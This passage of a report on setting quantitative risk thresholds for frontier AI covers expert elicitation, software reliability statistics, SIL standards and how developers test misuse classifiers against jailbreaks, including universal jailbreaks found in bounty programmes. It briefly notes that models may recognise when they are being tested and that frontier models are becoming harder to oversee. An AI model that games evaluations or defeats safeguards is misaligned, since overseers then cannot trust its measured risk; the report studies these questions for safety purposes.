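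In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total losses, in some cases more than ten times as large. The estimates for the eight scenarios that no human panel assessed may therefore understate the risk.

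### Networks and tenfold bands

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose setting thresholds with Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with a probability for each state a variable can take and arrows showing which variables influence others. Murray and colleagues' models are fairly simple Bayesian networks. The Berkeley researchers want networks that also include defenders' responses and give a probability that the risk is, say, "high" or "intolerable".

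Phishing is one case study. In a 2024 experiment, 54% of recipients clicked on links in messages that an AI system had researched and written. The rate was about the same for messages by human experts and 12% for ordinary phishing messages. If half of all phishing messages are AI-written and the rest are ordinary, the average click rate is 0.5 × 54% + 0.5 × 12% = 33%. If new evidence suggests that the AI-written share is 90%, the analyst changes that one number and the average rises to about 50%.

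An analyst can also reason backwards from a bad outcome to its likely causes. If half of the messages are AI-written, a message that someone clicked has an 82% chance of being AI-written (27 ÷ 33).

Bayesian networks have helped analysts in other fields assess accidents with few past cases to count, such as ship collisions and chain reactions at chemical plants. Analysts still need numbers for every arrow in the network. If ten yes-or-no variables influence an eleventh, someone may have to supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations. A standard network also cannot contain loops of arrows, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders reacting to each other.

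Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, cover a wider range of harms and ask for less precision. Probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear and aerospace engineers use, breaks a possible accident into smaller events, estimates the probability of each and combines them. In the AI version, assessors consider what a model can do, what it knows and what it has access to. They trace paths from these features to harms in society, and work backwards from the harms. They record their assumptions and rate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. A software tool then combines these ratings into a report card.

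A tenfold band is as wide as a SIL band, so an assessor who reliably chose the right band would know enough to set a safeguard's level. Wisakanto and colleagues' bands convey the uncertainty in weak evidence more honestly than a single figure does, but they do not make the evidence stronger.

### Trials with people

Uplift trials, which compare people who have an AI model with people who do not, could replace some of the experts' guesses with measurements. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a future in which risk models use results from such trials and from better tests more directly. For example, a test could measure how well an AI model finds previously unknown flaws in real software.

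The phishing experiment is close to an uplift trial because it compared AI-written messages with conventional ones. It also offers a small check on forecasting. In 2022, Lohn and Jackson modelled how AI might affect cyber threats. In their model, AI matched human experts, at a click rate of 30%, only under the most optimistic assumptions about AI capabilities. In the phishing experiment two years later, AI matched human experts at a click rate of 54%.

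This is weak evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, since click rates depend heavily on the setting. An automated tool from 2018 had already achieved click rates of 30% to 66% in one experiment. But underestimating AI is the more dangerous error, because it would lead a company to accept safeguards that were too weak.

Trials are least practical for the most serious threats. Murray and colleagues point out that nobody can run a realistic trial of elite state hackers attacking espionage targets, and that trials can only measure existing models. In biology, researchers could ask novices to do harmless laboratory work with and without a model. The results would help estimate the chance that an attempt to make a weapon succeeds, but not how many people would try.

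A comparison group of attackers who don't use AI is also becoming harder to find. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, notes that attackers are building AI into their operations in ways that are not obvious. Records of recent attacks will therefore become less and less useful for estimating what criminals could do without AI. Researchers may have to recruit people specially to find out.

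### Should experts judge the total instead?

It may be better to ask experts for one estimate of the total damage than for a long chain of small estimates. A company could show them a model, describe what it can do and ask how much damage it is likely to cause in a year. An expert who thinks about the total can allow for reactions that a chain leaves out. More criminals will try an attack if it becomes profitable, and if losses mount, companies will improve their defences and governments may intervene.

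Murray and colleagues' models hold defences fixed, which could greatly affect their estimates. In the phishing experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet also detected 97.25% of phishing messages with no false alarms. If every recipient had a filter that good, the share of AI-written messages that got a click would fall from 54% to about 1.5%.

The steps may also be correlated. A model with five uncertain quantities has ten pairs that could be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. At the workshop, Jackson and colleagues heard that most current models assume independence, which is rarely justified. Estimating all the correlations would give the experts still more questions to answer.

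One argument for estimating a risk in small steps is that narrow questions are easier to answer. Two experts who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, and the totals alone would not reveal this. A total also doesn't show a company which step to guard. Older research on elicitation favours breaking questions down too, although it predates these models. However, agreement about the steps can hide disagreement about the total, because experts who accept every probability may reject the way the researchers combined them.

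Direct judgements are also difficult to rely on when experts disagree widely, as they do about existential risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the estimates of 1,321 AI researchers with those of language models. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean 16.2%, but the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A regulator would need no safeguards if the risk were 0%, and could hardly permit the technology if it were 70%.

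The language models agreed much more closely. The middle 90% gave estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%, and 88% of the answers named loss of control as the main cause. This agreement is weak evidence of accuracy, because the models learned from much of the same human writing. Estimates also rose with the price of the model, from 7.0% for a typical cheap model to 13.2% for an expensive one. Murray and colleagues' simulated experts also agreed more than the human experts did, possibly because one model played all five roles and so the opinions were not independent.

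Asking the same experts to estimate both the steps and the total would be useful. A large gap between the two would suggest that the chain had left something out or that the experts had not thought through what their total implied.

### Missing data and unlisted attacks

Even ordinary ransomware is poorly documented, since gangs do not publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. Murray and colleagues cite one average ransom payment of about $550,000 and another, from a year earlier, of $3.9 million. The share of victims who pay is about 30% in two sources and 56% in another.

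The researchers could at least check their baseline against an outside figure. Their assumptions, scaled up to all ransomware gangs, imply about $600 million a year in ransoms, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analysis firm Chainalysis reported for 2024. Nobody can check an estimate of the yearly number of AI-assisted pandemics this way.

The test scores are an imperfect substitute for this missing evidence. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench covers social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access or money. The researchers had no better test, so they used Cybench, with its cryptography puzzles, to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations. Workshop participants added that models may recognise when they are being tested, and that developers may game the tests. A good score shows that a model has an ability, but is weak evidence of how often people would use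 it to cause harm.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's models solved about 20% of Cybench in February 2025 and more than half by October. By September 2026, OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical for cyberattacks. The middle column of the ransomware table therefore describes an older generation of AI than attackers probably use now, and the experts would have to extrapolate to assess the new one.

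Unlisted scenarios are harder to correct for, because they make the estimated total risk too low by an unknown amount. A developer could appear to meet its risk target only because it overlooked a danger. Murray and colleagues narrowed their nine scenarios to make them easier to estimate, so the results do not add up to the total risk from cyberattacks. Their method also cannot handle an entirely new kind of attack. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

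Critics can reasonably complain of false precision. One table in Murray and colleagues' paper gives the top of the range for 2025's AI to a hundredth of a cent ($1,748,881,431.3670), though the estimate is perhaps accurate only to within a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using the exact figures for decisions and publish them to invite corrections.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

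Nuclear engineers also began with little accident data. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the chance of a catastrophic reactor failure by combining the probabilities of smaller failures. The study drew heavy criticism, and the Commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had concentrated on, and minor failures led to the accident at Three Mile Island later in 1979.

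The study was therefore useful before its probabilities could be trusted, and AI risk models could be too. Relying on expert judgement does not in itself disqualify an estimate, since the Commission still uses such judgement to estimate the risks of power plants. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for severe AI risks. Estimating the cost of a specified disaster would help measure its severity, but a risk target also depends on how often such a disaster is expected to happen.

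Wide ranges can also be good enough to rank options. In the ransomware model, a measure that halves the chance of initial access halves the loss, whether the loss is $9 million or $1.7 billion, so it beats a measure that cuts the gangs' chance of spreading through the network by a fifth. An error in the number of gangs does not change this ranking, because it affects both options equally. The error does matter when a company compares a cyber safeguard with a biological one, or compares the total with a fixed limit, as it must to derive a tier from a risk target.

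The comparison with nuclear power is weakest for the AI system itself. Engineers can divide a power system into components, measure how often each fails and calculate the effect on the whole. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a neural network does not divide up this way, and that an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. They liken the task to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Attackers make the risk even harder to estimate because, unlike physical causes of failure such as corrosion, they look for whichever path the analyst has underestimated.

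Reactors also run for decades, which gave engineers time to compare their estimates with experience. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing a cyber network by asking whether it would have predicted later incidents. One candidate for such a test is the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Such tests can improve the method for the next model, but the developer may have replaced the current model by the time its estimate is corrected.

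## Showing that a safeguard is reliable enough

After a regulator or company has worked out that a safeguard may fail no more than once in 100 or 10,000 uses, someone has to check whether the safeguard meets that limit. The most direct way is to test it repeatedly and count the failures.

### How many trials it takes

If a safeguard fails each trial independently with probability p, the chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A safeguard that fails once in 100 times would pass 100 trials in a row about 37% of the time, so a perfect record of that length is weak evidence of a lower failure rate. It would pass 460 in a row only about 1% of the time.

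Testers who want 99% confidence look for the number of trials at which a safeguard no better than p would have only a 1% chance of a perfect record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.01

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.01 ÷ ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.01 is about −4.6, so n is about 4.6 ÷ p. For 95% confidence, n is about 3 ÷ p.

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials for 95% confidence | Trials for 99% confidence |
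|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 | 460 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 0.00001 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

For a function that works continuously, reliability is measured over hours of operation instead of trials. Ruling out a rate of one failure per billion hours takes 4.6 billion hours without a failure, or about 525,000 years.

The gas plant's shutdown, which needed a PFD of 0.002, would have to pass about 2,300 trials. The vessel it protects has a dangerous overpressure once every ten years, so waiting for 2,300 real ones would take 23,000 years. If engineers could simulate an overpressure every ten minutes, they would finish in 16 days.

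Testers can allow one failure if they decide to in advance, but they then need about 660 trials instead of 460 to rule out a failure probability of 0.01. They must also leave the safeguard unchanged after the failure, because a repaired safeguard is a new one with no test record.

IEC 61508 includes a table of this kind as guidance for software that already has a history of use. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces it. The table calls for enough trials to reach the strict end of each SIL band. For SIL 1 that is 460 trials, although 44 would be enough to show with 99% confidence that a PFD is below 0.1.

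### Why software cannot be tested to the highest levels

Software can be given a failure probability even though its failures are systematic. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the randomness comes from the program's surroundings. Nobody can predict when an input that triggers a failure will arrive, so the failures look random to the people who depend on the program.

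Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. On average, one copy would run for ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average to see a failure, and fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely run more than ten at once.

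Testing takes far less time if a system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so each hour of flight is at least 36,000 trials. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system handling one input a month could be tested to the same standard in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They set this case aside because life-critical real-time systems seldom work that way. An emergency shutdown system, or a chatbot filter that has to meet a target per request, is closer to this case.

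Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a test with no failures. If the observer starts with no opinion about the program's reliability and it runs for t₀ hours without failure, the chance that it runs for a further t hours without failure is t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer could expect a million failure-free hours after that test only if they already expected them before it.

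Other evidence adds less than one might hope. Repairing each fault as it appears brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault.

A development method's good track record does only a little to show that its next product will be reliable enough. If the method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, that chance is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the next product falls short.

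Companies can also have separate teams write the same program and use the answer most versions give. If three versions each failed independently once in 1,000 times, a majority would be wrong about three times in a million, a more than 300-fold improvement. In practice the versions tend to fail together, because an input that is hard for one team is usually hard for the others. Daniels and Tudor cite an estimate from one experiment that majority voting among three versions improved reliability by a factor of five to nine.

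Some software may nonetheless be very reliable. Littlewood and Strigini note that US telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. They argue that nobody could have justified confidence in that level of reliability before the switches had been in use for years.

Daniels and Tudor object to the statistics themselves. They describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without failure by the end of 28 February 2020, then failed the next day. Before that failure, testers might have felt sure that the program was correct. But using the formula, they could have claimed with 99% confidence only that it failed no more than once in about 7,600 hours. Its actual rate of one failure in four years is lower than that limit.

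The more serious problem in the example is that every copy of the program in the world would fail on the same day, which an average failure rate does not show.

### Do the prescribed methods deliver the reliability?

Statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate failure rates only down to about one in 1,000 to 10,000 hours, according to *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010). For continuous functions, even SIL 1, the lowest level, allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. For software, the IEC therefore relies on prescribed development methods, and critics have asked for evidence that these methods produce the failure rates attached to each level.

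Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the choice of methods for each SIL a set of value judgements. Following these methods, however carefully, does not necessarily achieve the SIL, and if it did, nobody could prove it. When a system is required to be SIL 3 and its developers follow the SIL 3 process, they have shown only that they followed the process. Redmill warns against concluding from this that the system is SIL 3.

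John McDermid, a safety researcher at the University of York, made a stronger criticism in 2001. Habli and colleagues quote him as saying that the evidence did not support the assumption that the processes for higher levels produce software that fails less often, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive.

Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, found "no technical basis" for the link between methods and rates, and tested it on a real project. Developers had followed a SIL 1 process to write a safety-related program of 200,000 lines. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous, and Bishop estimated from the trend that one or two dangerous faults remained. A worst-case formula then gives the rate of dangerous failures:

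rate ≤ N ÷ (e × T)

N is the number of dangerous faults remaining, T is the number of hours of testing, and e is about 2.718. After 1,060 hours of testing, the program might fail dangerously once every 1,440 to 2,880 hours, 35 to 70 times as often as SIL 1 allows.

The formula is deliberately pessimistic. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Even Bishop's most optimistic estimate, one dangerous failure in 14,000 hours, did not meet SIL 1. The system was still safe enough because other protections would have limited the harm.

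Bishop also found that a smaller program of 10,000 lines, developed with the same methods, would have about a twentieth as many faults and would probably meet SIL 1. A list of methods that doesn't account for program size therefore cannot guarantee a failure rate.

Defenders have two main replies. Habli and colleagues accept that a good process does not guarantee a good product, but argue that it makes evidence about the product, such as test results and mathematical proofs, more trustworthy. They want developers to add an explicit argument connecting this evidence to each safety function. Such an argument would expose weak reasoning but would not produce a failure rate.

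The other reply is to count failures in the field. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) gathered published figures on railway signalling equipment built to SIL 4 or its equivalent. The equipment had run for about 710 million hours, and Short knew of no accident caused by its failure. Assuming one accident, to be cautious, gives a rate of about 1.4 per billion hours.

However, SIL 4 limits dangerous failures, most of which do not cause an accident. Short had to estimate the number of dangerous failures by analogy with trains that pass red signals. In Britain, about one in 500 of these incidents that could have caused an accident did cause one. Assuming 100 to 1,000 dangerous failures per accident, Short calculated a rate of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures an hour, which is the SIL 2 band. Including plausible guesses for equipment with no published figures would lower the rate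 to about 10⁻⁸, the upper limit of the SIL 4 band.

This is encouraging, since SIL 2 performance is still good. But Short's data include no signalling equipment built with weaker methods for comparison, so they cannot show how much the SIL 4 methods contributed. Signalling is also a well-understood task that changes slowly. The evidence took three decades to accumulate, while AI developers replace their models within months.

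### Machine learning outside the safety function

Machine learning widens the gap between method and result, because a model's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. One aviation software test, for instance, runs every statement in the program. Nearly any input runs most of a neural network's code, so passing that test is little evidence of how the network will behave on the next input. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues at the train maker Alstom list this among the limits of traditional methods that ISO and IEC acknowledge in their guidance on AI.

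That guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024. It classifies an AI component by technology class and usage level. The technology class, which the draft third edition of IEC 61508 also uses, indicates how far existing safety standards can deal with the component. The usage level describes the component's job, with six levels from A1, where the AI makes automated decisions within a safety system, to D, where it has no part in the safety function and cannot interfere with it.

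*Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) gives an example of level D. When a ship takes on compressed hydrogen, a leak in an enclosed space can build up to a flammable mixture. A conventional emergency shutdown closes the valves when the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, about 4% in air. Flehmig and colleagues add two AI models that estimate the size of the leak and forecast how the gas will spread, so that operators can act before the shutdown triggers.

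The forecasts have an average error of about 0.018, nearly twice the sensors' margin of 0.01. Such an error could cause a needless intervention or a missed warning, but the shutdown would still work. The models and the shutdown are not completely separate, however, because they can use the same sensors, and a faulty sensor could give both wrong readings.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 also suggests ways to contain an AI component that has more responsibility. Engineers can give it a conventional backup, restrict its actions to a known safe range, or have several models vote. Voting is less effective when the models make the same mistakes, a weakness already seen in conventional software, and models trained on similar data may well do so.

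Railways are also cautious, and currently use AI only where safety does not depend on it, according to Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. Developers of AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy. A model that was 99% accurate and made one decision a minute would be wrong 0.6 times an hour. It would meet even SIL 1 only if no more than one in 60,000 of those errors were dangerous.

A fuller document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft when Flehmig and colleagues wrote in 2026, and they knew of no finished standard on the subject. Engineers who want to use a learned component in a safety function therefore have guidance but no settled way to claim a SIL for it.

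AI developers cannot easily copy the usual solution. A conventional controller can enforce a pressure limit, but nobody has written a simple rule that recognises every dangerous answer a chatbot might give. The classifiers that block such answers are themselves learned models and would probably fall near level A1, at the opposite end of the scale from the hydrogen forecasts.

### What tests of misuse classifiers show

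*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of such classifiers on a version of its model Claude, using 10,000 computer-generated attempts to obtain dangerous information. The classifiers reduced the share of attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary users' requests and increased computation by about 24%.

A second generation reduced these drawbacks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic, or 500 in a million harmless requests instead of 3,800. False alarms also matter for safety, because a company whose filter annoys customers has a reason to make it less sensitive. Chemical plant operators have the same reason to loosen shutdown systems that trip needlessly.

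A failure rate of 4.4% corresponds to a PFD of 0.044, within the SIL 1 band. With 10,000 trials, the margin of error would be only about 0.4 percentage points either way. A developer could also run enough trials to test against a stricter target, since a computer could quickly complete the 46,000 needed for a PFD of 0.0001 and repeat them whenever the developer changed the classifier.

A safeguard's failure rate is hard to state because it depends on what counts as a trial. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get answers to eight dangerous questions past its classifiers. In about 300,000 conversations, 339 people took part, and four of them got answers to all eight. That is one complete success per 75,000 conversations, which would be in the SIL 4 band, but one per 85 people, which would be in SIL 1. To estimate the risk from determined attackers, an analyst should count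 people, since an attacker can keep trying.

Even that figure assumes the attackers work separately. At least one of the four found a universal jailbreak. If its finder had published it and Anthropic had not responded, it would have become a common-cause failure.

Attackers also choose their inputs. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure applies only to the environment in which testers measured it, and that test cases must resemble real use. For a misuse classifier, real use includes whatever attackers think of after the test, so testers cannot draw a representative sample.

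Test prompts are not independent. Suppose 46,000 prompts are variations on 50 basic ideas, and the classifier either catches every variation of an idea or misses them all. The test then amounts to 50 trials. After a perfect score, we could be 99% confident only that the failure probability is below about 9%. If all 46,000 prompts were independent, the same score would lower that bound to about 0.01%.

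Human testers better predict what attackers will try, but there are few of them. Cunningham and colleagues reported that experts spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the second-generation system without finding a universal jailbreak that produced answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. If each hour had the same chance of success, this result would rule out, with 99% confidence, a rate above one such jailbreak per 370 hours. A small group could put in that many hours within weeks.

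The effort an attack requires may be a more useful measure than a failure rate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. But the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Measuring effort captures this progress, which a count of failed systems would miss, but it does not show how many attackers will make the effort.

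### Grading protection by the attacker

Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which prevents a system from harming its surroundings, from security, which prevents hostile surroundings from harming the system. A misuse classifier has to provide both. Security specialists have long had to grade protection without a failure rate, usually by specifying the kind of attacker a system should withstand.

IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, has four security levels of this kind. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the research organisation RAND proposed five such levels for protecting the weights of AI models.

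| Level | IEC 62443: protection against | RAND: protection against |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | Amateurs |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks with simple means and few resources | Professionals who attack opportunistically |
| 3 | Sophisticated attacks with moderate resources and specialist skills | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Sophisticated attacks with extensive resources and high motivation | Routine operations by the most capable states |
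| 5 | No such level | Those states' highest-priority operations |

The IEC security levels look like SILs, and the same plant may have both, but the security levels don't include a probability of failure. A SIL 3 shutdown system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, whereas a system at IEC security level 3 should withstand a certain kind of attacker. RAND's definitions require only that a system can "likely" stop the attackers at its level.

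These scales are easier to test against than a failure rate. A company can hire people with roughly the skills and budget of a criminal gang and see whether they get in. A break-in shows that the protection falls short, but if they fail, the company has only the result of one or a few trials.

To connect a security level with a risk target, an analyst would need to know how often each kind of attacker tries and how often each succeeds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer protects its weights to RAND's level 3. Criminal gangs attack five times a year and succeed 2% of the time, while a capable state attacks once every two years and succeeds 60% of the time. The expected number of thefts is 0.1 a year from gangs and 0.3 from states. Level 3 is not meant to stop capable states, which account for three quarters of the risk, so even perfect protection against gangs would only reduce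 the total from 0.4 to 0.3 thefts a year.

Grading safeguards by the kind of attacker they can withstand suits weight theft better than chatbot misuse. Thieves have to break in to get the weights, and the developer can close a route that earlier intruders used. But a novice may need only a minute to copy a jailbreak that an expert spent weeks finding, so a classifier that withstands novices does so only until an expert publishes a jailbreak that works. A developer that graded its classifiers this way would also need to state how quickly it could detect and fix a published weakness.

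Safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour are even harder to grade, because each new model may be better at defeating them. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

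## Whose risk is counted and who sets the limit

Better estimates and tests cannot settle whose risk and which harms a limit should cover, so someone must have the authority to decide. A limit of one catastrophe in 100,000 years could apply to a single model, a company or the whole industry. It could cover all the harm a model might do, or only the harm that would not have happened anyway with rival models.

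### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk a system poses. Marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline, such as rival models people can already use. In its earlier policies, Anthropic promised safeguards that would keep the absolute risk from its own models acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it could not provide them. It dropped that implied promise in version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026.

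Anthropic gave an argument with these steps:

1. The total risk of an AI catastrophe depends on what several developers do.
2. Society should care about that total, not about one company's share of it.
3. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. The company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research.
4. A pause by one careful company could therefore make the world less safe.
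5. A company should not promise to pause regardless of what its rivals do.

Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In announcing the change, Anthropic added that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It cited RAND's view that security against the top-priority operations of the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

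The most doubtful step is the claim about how a pause would affect other developers. Suppose five developers each add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 5 in 1,000. If one pauses, the total falls to 4 in 1,000 if the others' risk stays the same. The pause would increase the total only if the risk from each remaining developer rose by more than 25%. That could happen if they had relied heavily on the paused company's safety research, or had kept up their own safeguards only to match it. Anthropic's policy includes no estimate of the size of this effect.

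A pause could also make the others safer. GovAI argues that it would have credibly signaled that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the model's release would not have the same effect.

GovAI's researchers first reacted negatively to the change but later came to accept it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old promise had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer without equivalent protections had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds or was about to. GovAI thought that relying on this clause would have tempted the company to call its marginal risk small even when it was not. It preferred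 an open change of policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep, but worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

Anthropic kept some conditional promises. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a highly capable model of its own, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their safeguards or delay until it can. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is close behind, which was Anthropic's original worry. In that case, the policy relies on disclosure and approval. Anthropic must acknowledge when it considers the absolute risk significant, and its board and the trust that oversees it must approve any Risk Report in which marginal risk is a major factor in a decision to proceed.

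### How a moving baseline hides risk

The main objection to using rivals' models as the baseline is that small increases can add up to a large total risk even if every company obeys the rule. Suppose each new model may add at most 10% to the risk from models already on the market, and the industry releases ten models a year. The total could reach 2.6 times its starting level after one year (1.1¹⁰) and about 17 times after three, which would turn a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 into about 1 in 5,700.

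Marginal risk can also be close to zero for every model while the total is large. If five chatbots would each give a terrorist the same help, removing any one changes little, because the terrorist can use another. Each developer can truthfully say its own model makes almost no difference, and only a rule that covers all five can reduce the risk.

A fixed baseline avoids the first problem. The German railway rule uses the death rate of children to limit how much risk a new system may add, and that rate does not rise when another railway opens. OpenAI similarly compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021. The French railway test uses existing systems as its baseline, but those systems have an accident record and passengers willing to accept the risk, and a rival's AI model may have neither.

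A developer that promises to limit absolute risk could meet its own limit and still have almost no effect on the danger to the public, because other companies cause most of it. It therefore makes sense for a regulator to limit absolute risk across the industry and for a company to consider marginal risk when deciding how to act in the meantime. GovAI argues that a company that sees the problem as collective should push harder for regulation than Anthropic was doing in early 2026.

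### Dividing a limit among developers

A limit for the whole industry has to be shared out. Suppose society tolerates one AI catastrophe in 100,000 years. If five developers each treat that figure as their own limit and their risks add up, the total is five in 100,000, or one in 20,000 years. Equal shares would keep the total within the limit, but each share shrinks quickly as the regulator divides it further:

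| Division of the target | Largest yearly risk for each share |
|---|---|
| Whole industry | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five developers | 1 in 500,000 |
| Four models for each developer | 1 in 2 million |
| Three kinds of catastrophe for each model | 1 in 6 million |

Aviation regulators likewise divided a tolerable accident rate among an aircraft's failure conditions. But one manufacturer designs the whole aircraft and one authority approves it, so somebody can check that the shares add up to the total. No one has that role for the AI industry. If a sixth developer entered the market, each developer's share would fall from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 600,000, and the five existing companies would have to improve their safeguards because of a competitor's decision.

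The aviation limit also applies to each hour of flight, so the expected number of accidents grows with traffic. A limit on the risk from each AI conversation would work the same way. If people used AI ten times as much, the limit would allow ten times as many expected catastrophes, which few people would accept.

Equal shares are simple but not obviously fair or efficient. A company with a million users would get the same allowance as one with a billion. Shares proportional to use would correct that, but would reward companies for growing. A regulator could also give larger shares to the companies whose risk is most expensive to reduce. This would lower the total cost, but companies that had already invested in safety would resent it.

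Adding up the shares is also wrong for some dangers. It suits loss of control, since each company's systems could fail whatever the others do, but it suits misuse less well, because the same attackers can choose among all the models. In the earlier invented example, with ten serious attempts a year and a model that adds 1 in 10,000 to each attempt's chance of success, safeguards may fail no more than once in 100 attempts. If four developers' safeguards fail once in 1,000 attempts and a fifth's fail once in ten, determined attackers will use the fifth developer's model. The total is then 10 × 0.0001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, ten times the limit. Strengthening the other four models' safeguards would barely reduce it, so a common minimum standard would protect the public better than a set of shares.

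### When the harm could be extinction

The rules for industrial accidents are based on the assumption that even a terrible accident does limited harm. A regulator who applies them to human extinction has to extrapolate far beyond the cases they were written for, and different rules then give vastly different answers.

With about 8 billion people alive, a one in a million yearly chance of extinction amounts to 8,000 expected deaths a year. At HSE's value of £1 million for preventing a death, removing the risk would be worth £8 billion a year. Many people would object that extinction is worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because it also prevents all future lives. Counting those lives brings back the earlier problem of an expected loss with no upper bound.

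HSE's limits on individual risk are even more permissive. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the chance that it happens. The limit for the public would therefore allow a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction each year, or about 1% over a century. The societal-risk criterion is far stricter, because extinction would kill 160 million times as many people as the 50-death accident that HSE tolerated once in 5,000 years.

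| Existing rule, extended to extinction | Highest tolerable yearly chance |
|---|---|
| HSE's individual limit for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| HSE's broadly acceptable risk | 1 in 1 million |
| US nuclear goal for prompt deaths | 1 in 2 million |
| HSE's societal criterion, ten times the deaths ten times rarer | 1 in 800 billion |
| Same criterion, ten times the deaths a hundred times rarer | About 1 in 10²⁰ |

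The regulators did not intend any of these uses. The societal criteria lead to limits nobody could verify, since 800 billion years is nearly 60 times the age of the universe. The individual limits are easier to work with, but they leave out everything that makes extinction different from an ordinary death.

Even the most permissive limit in the table would be hard to meet if current opinion is roughly right. The median AI researcher in the survey described earlier put existential risk from AI at 5%. Spread evenly over a century, that would be about 1 in 2,000 a year, five times HSE's limit for the public. The researchers disagreed so widely that this comparison is weak evidence of the actual risk, but it means the choice between the stricter limits may not matter yet.

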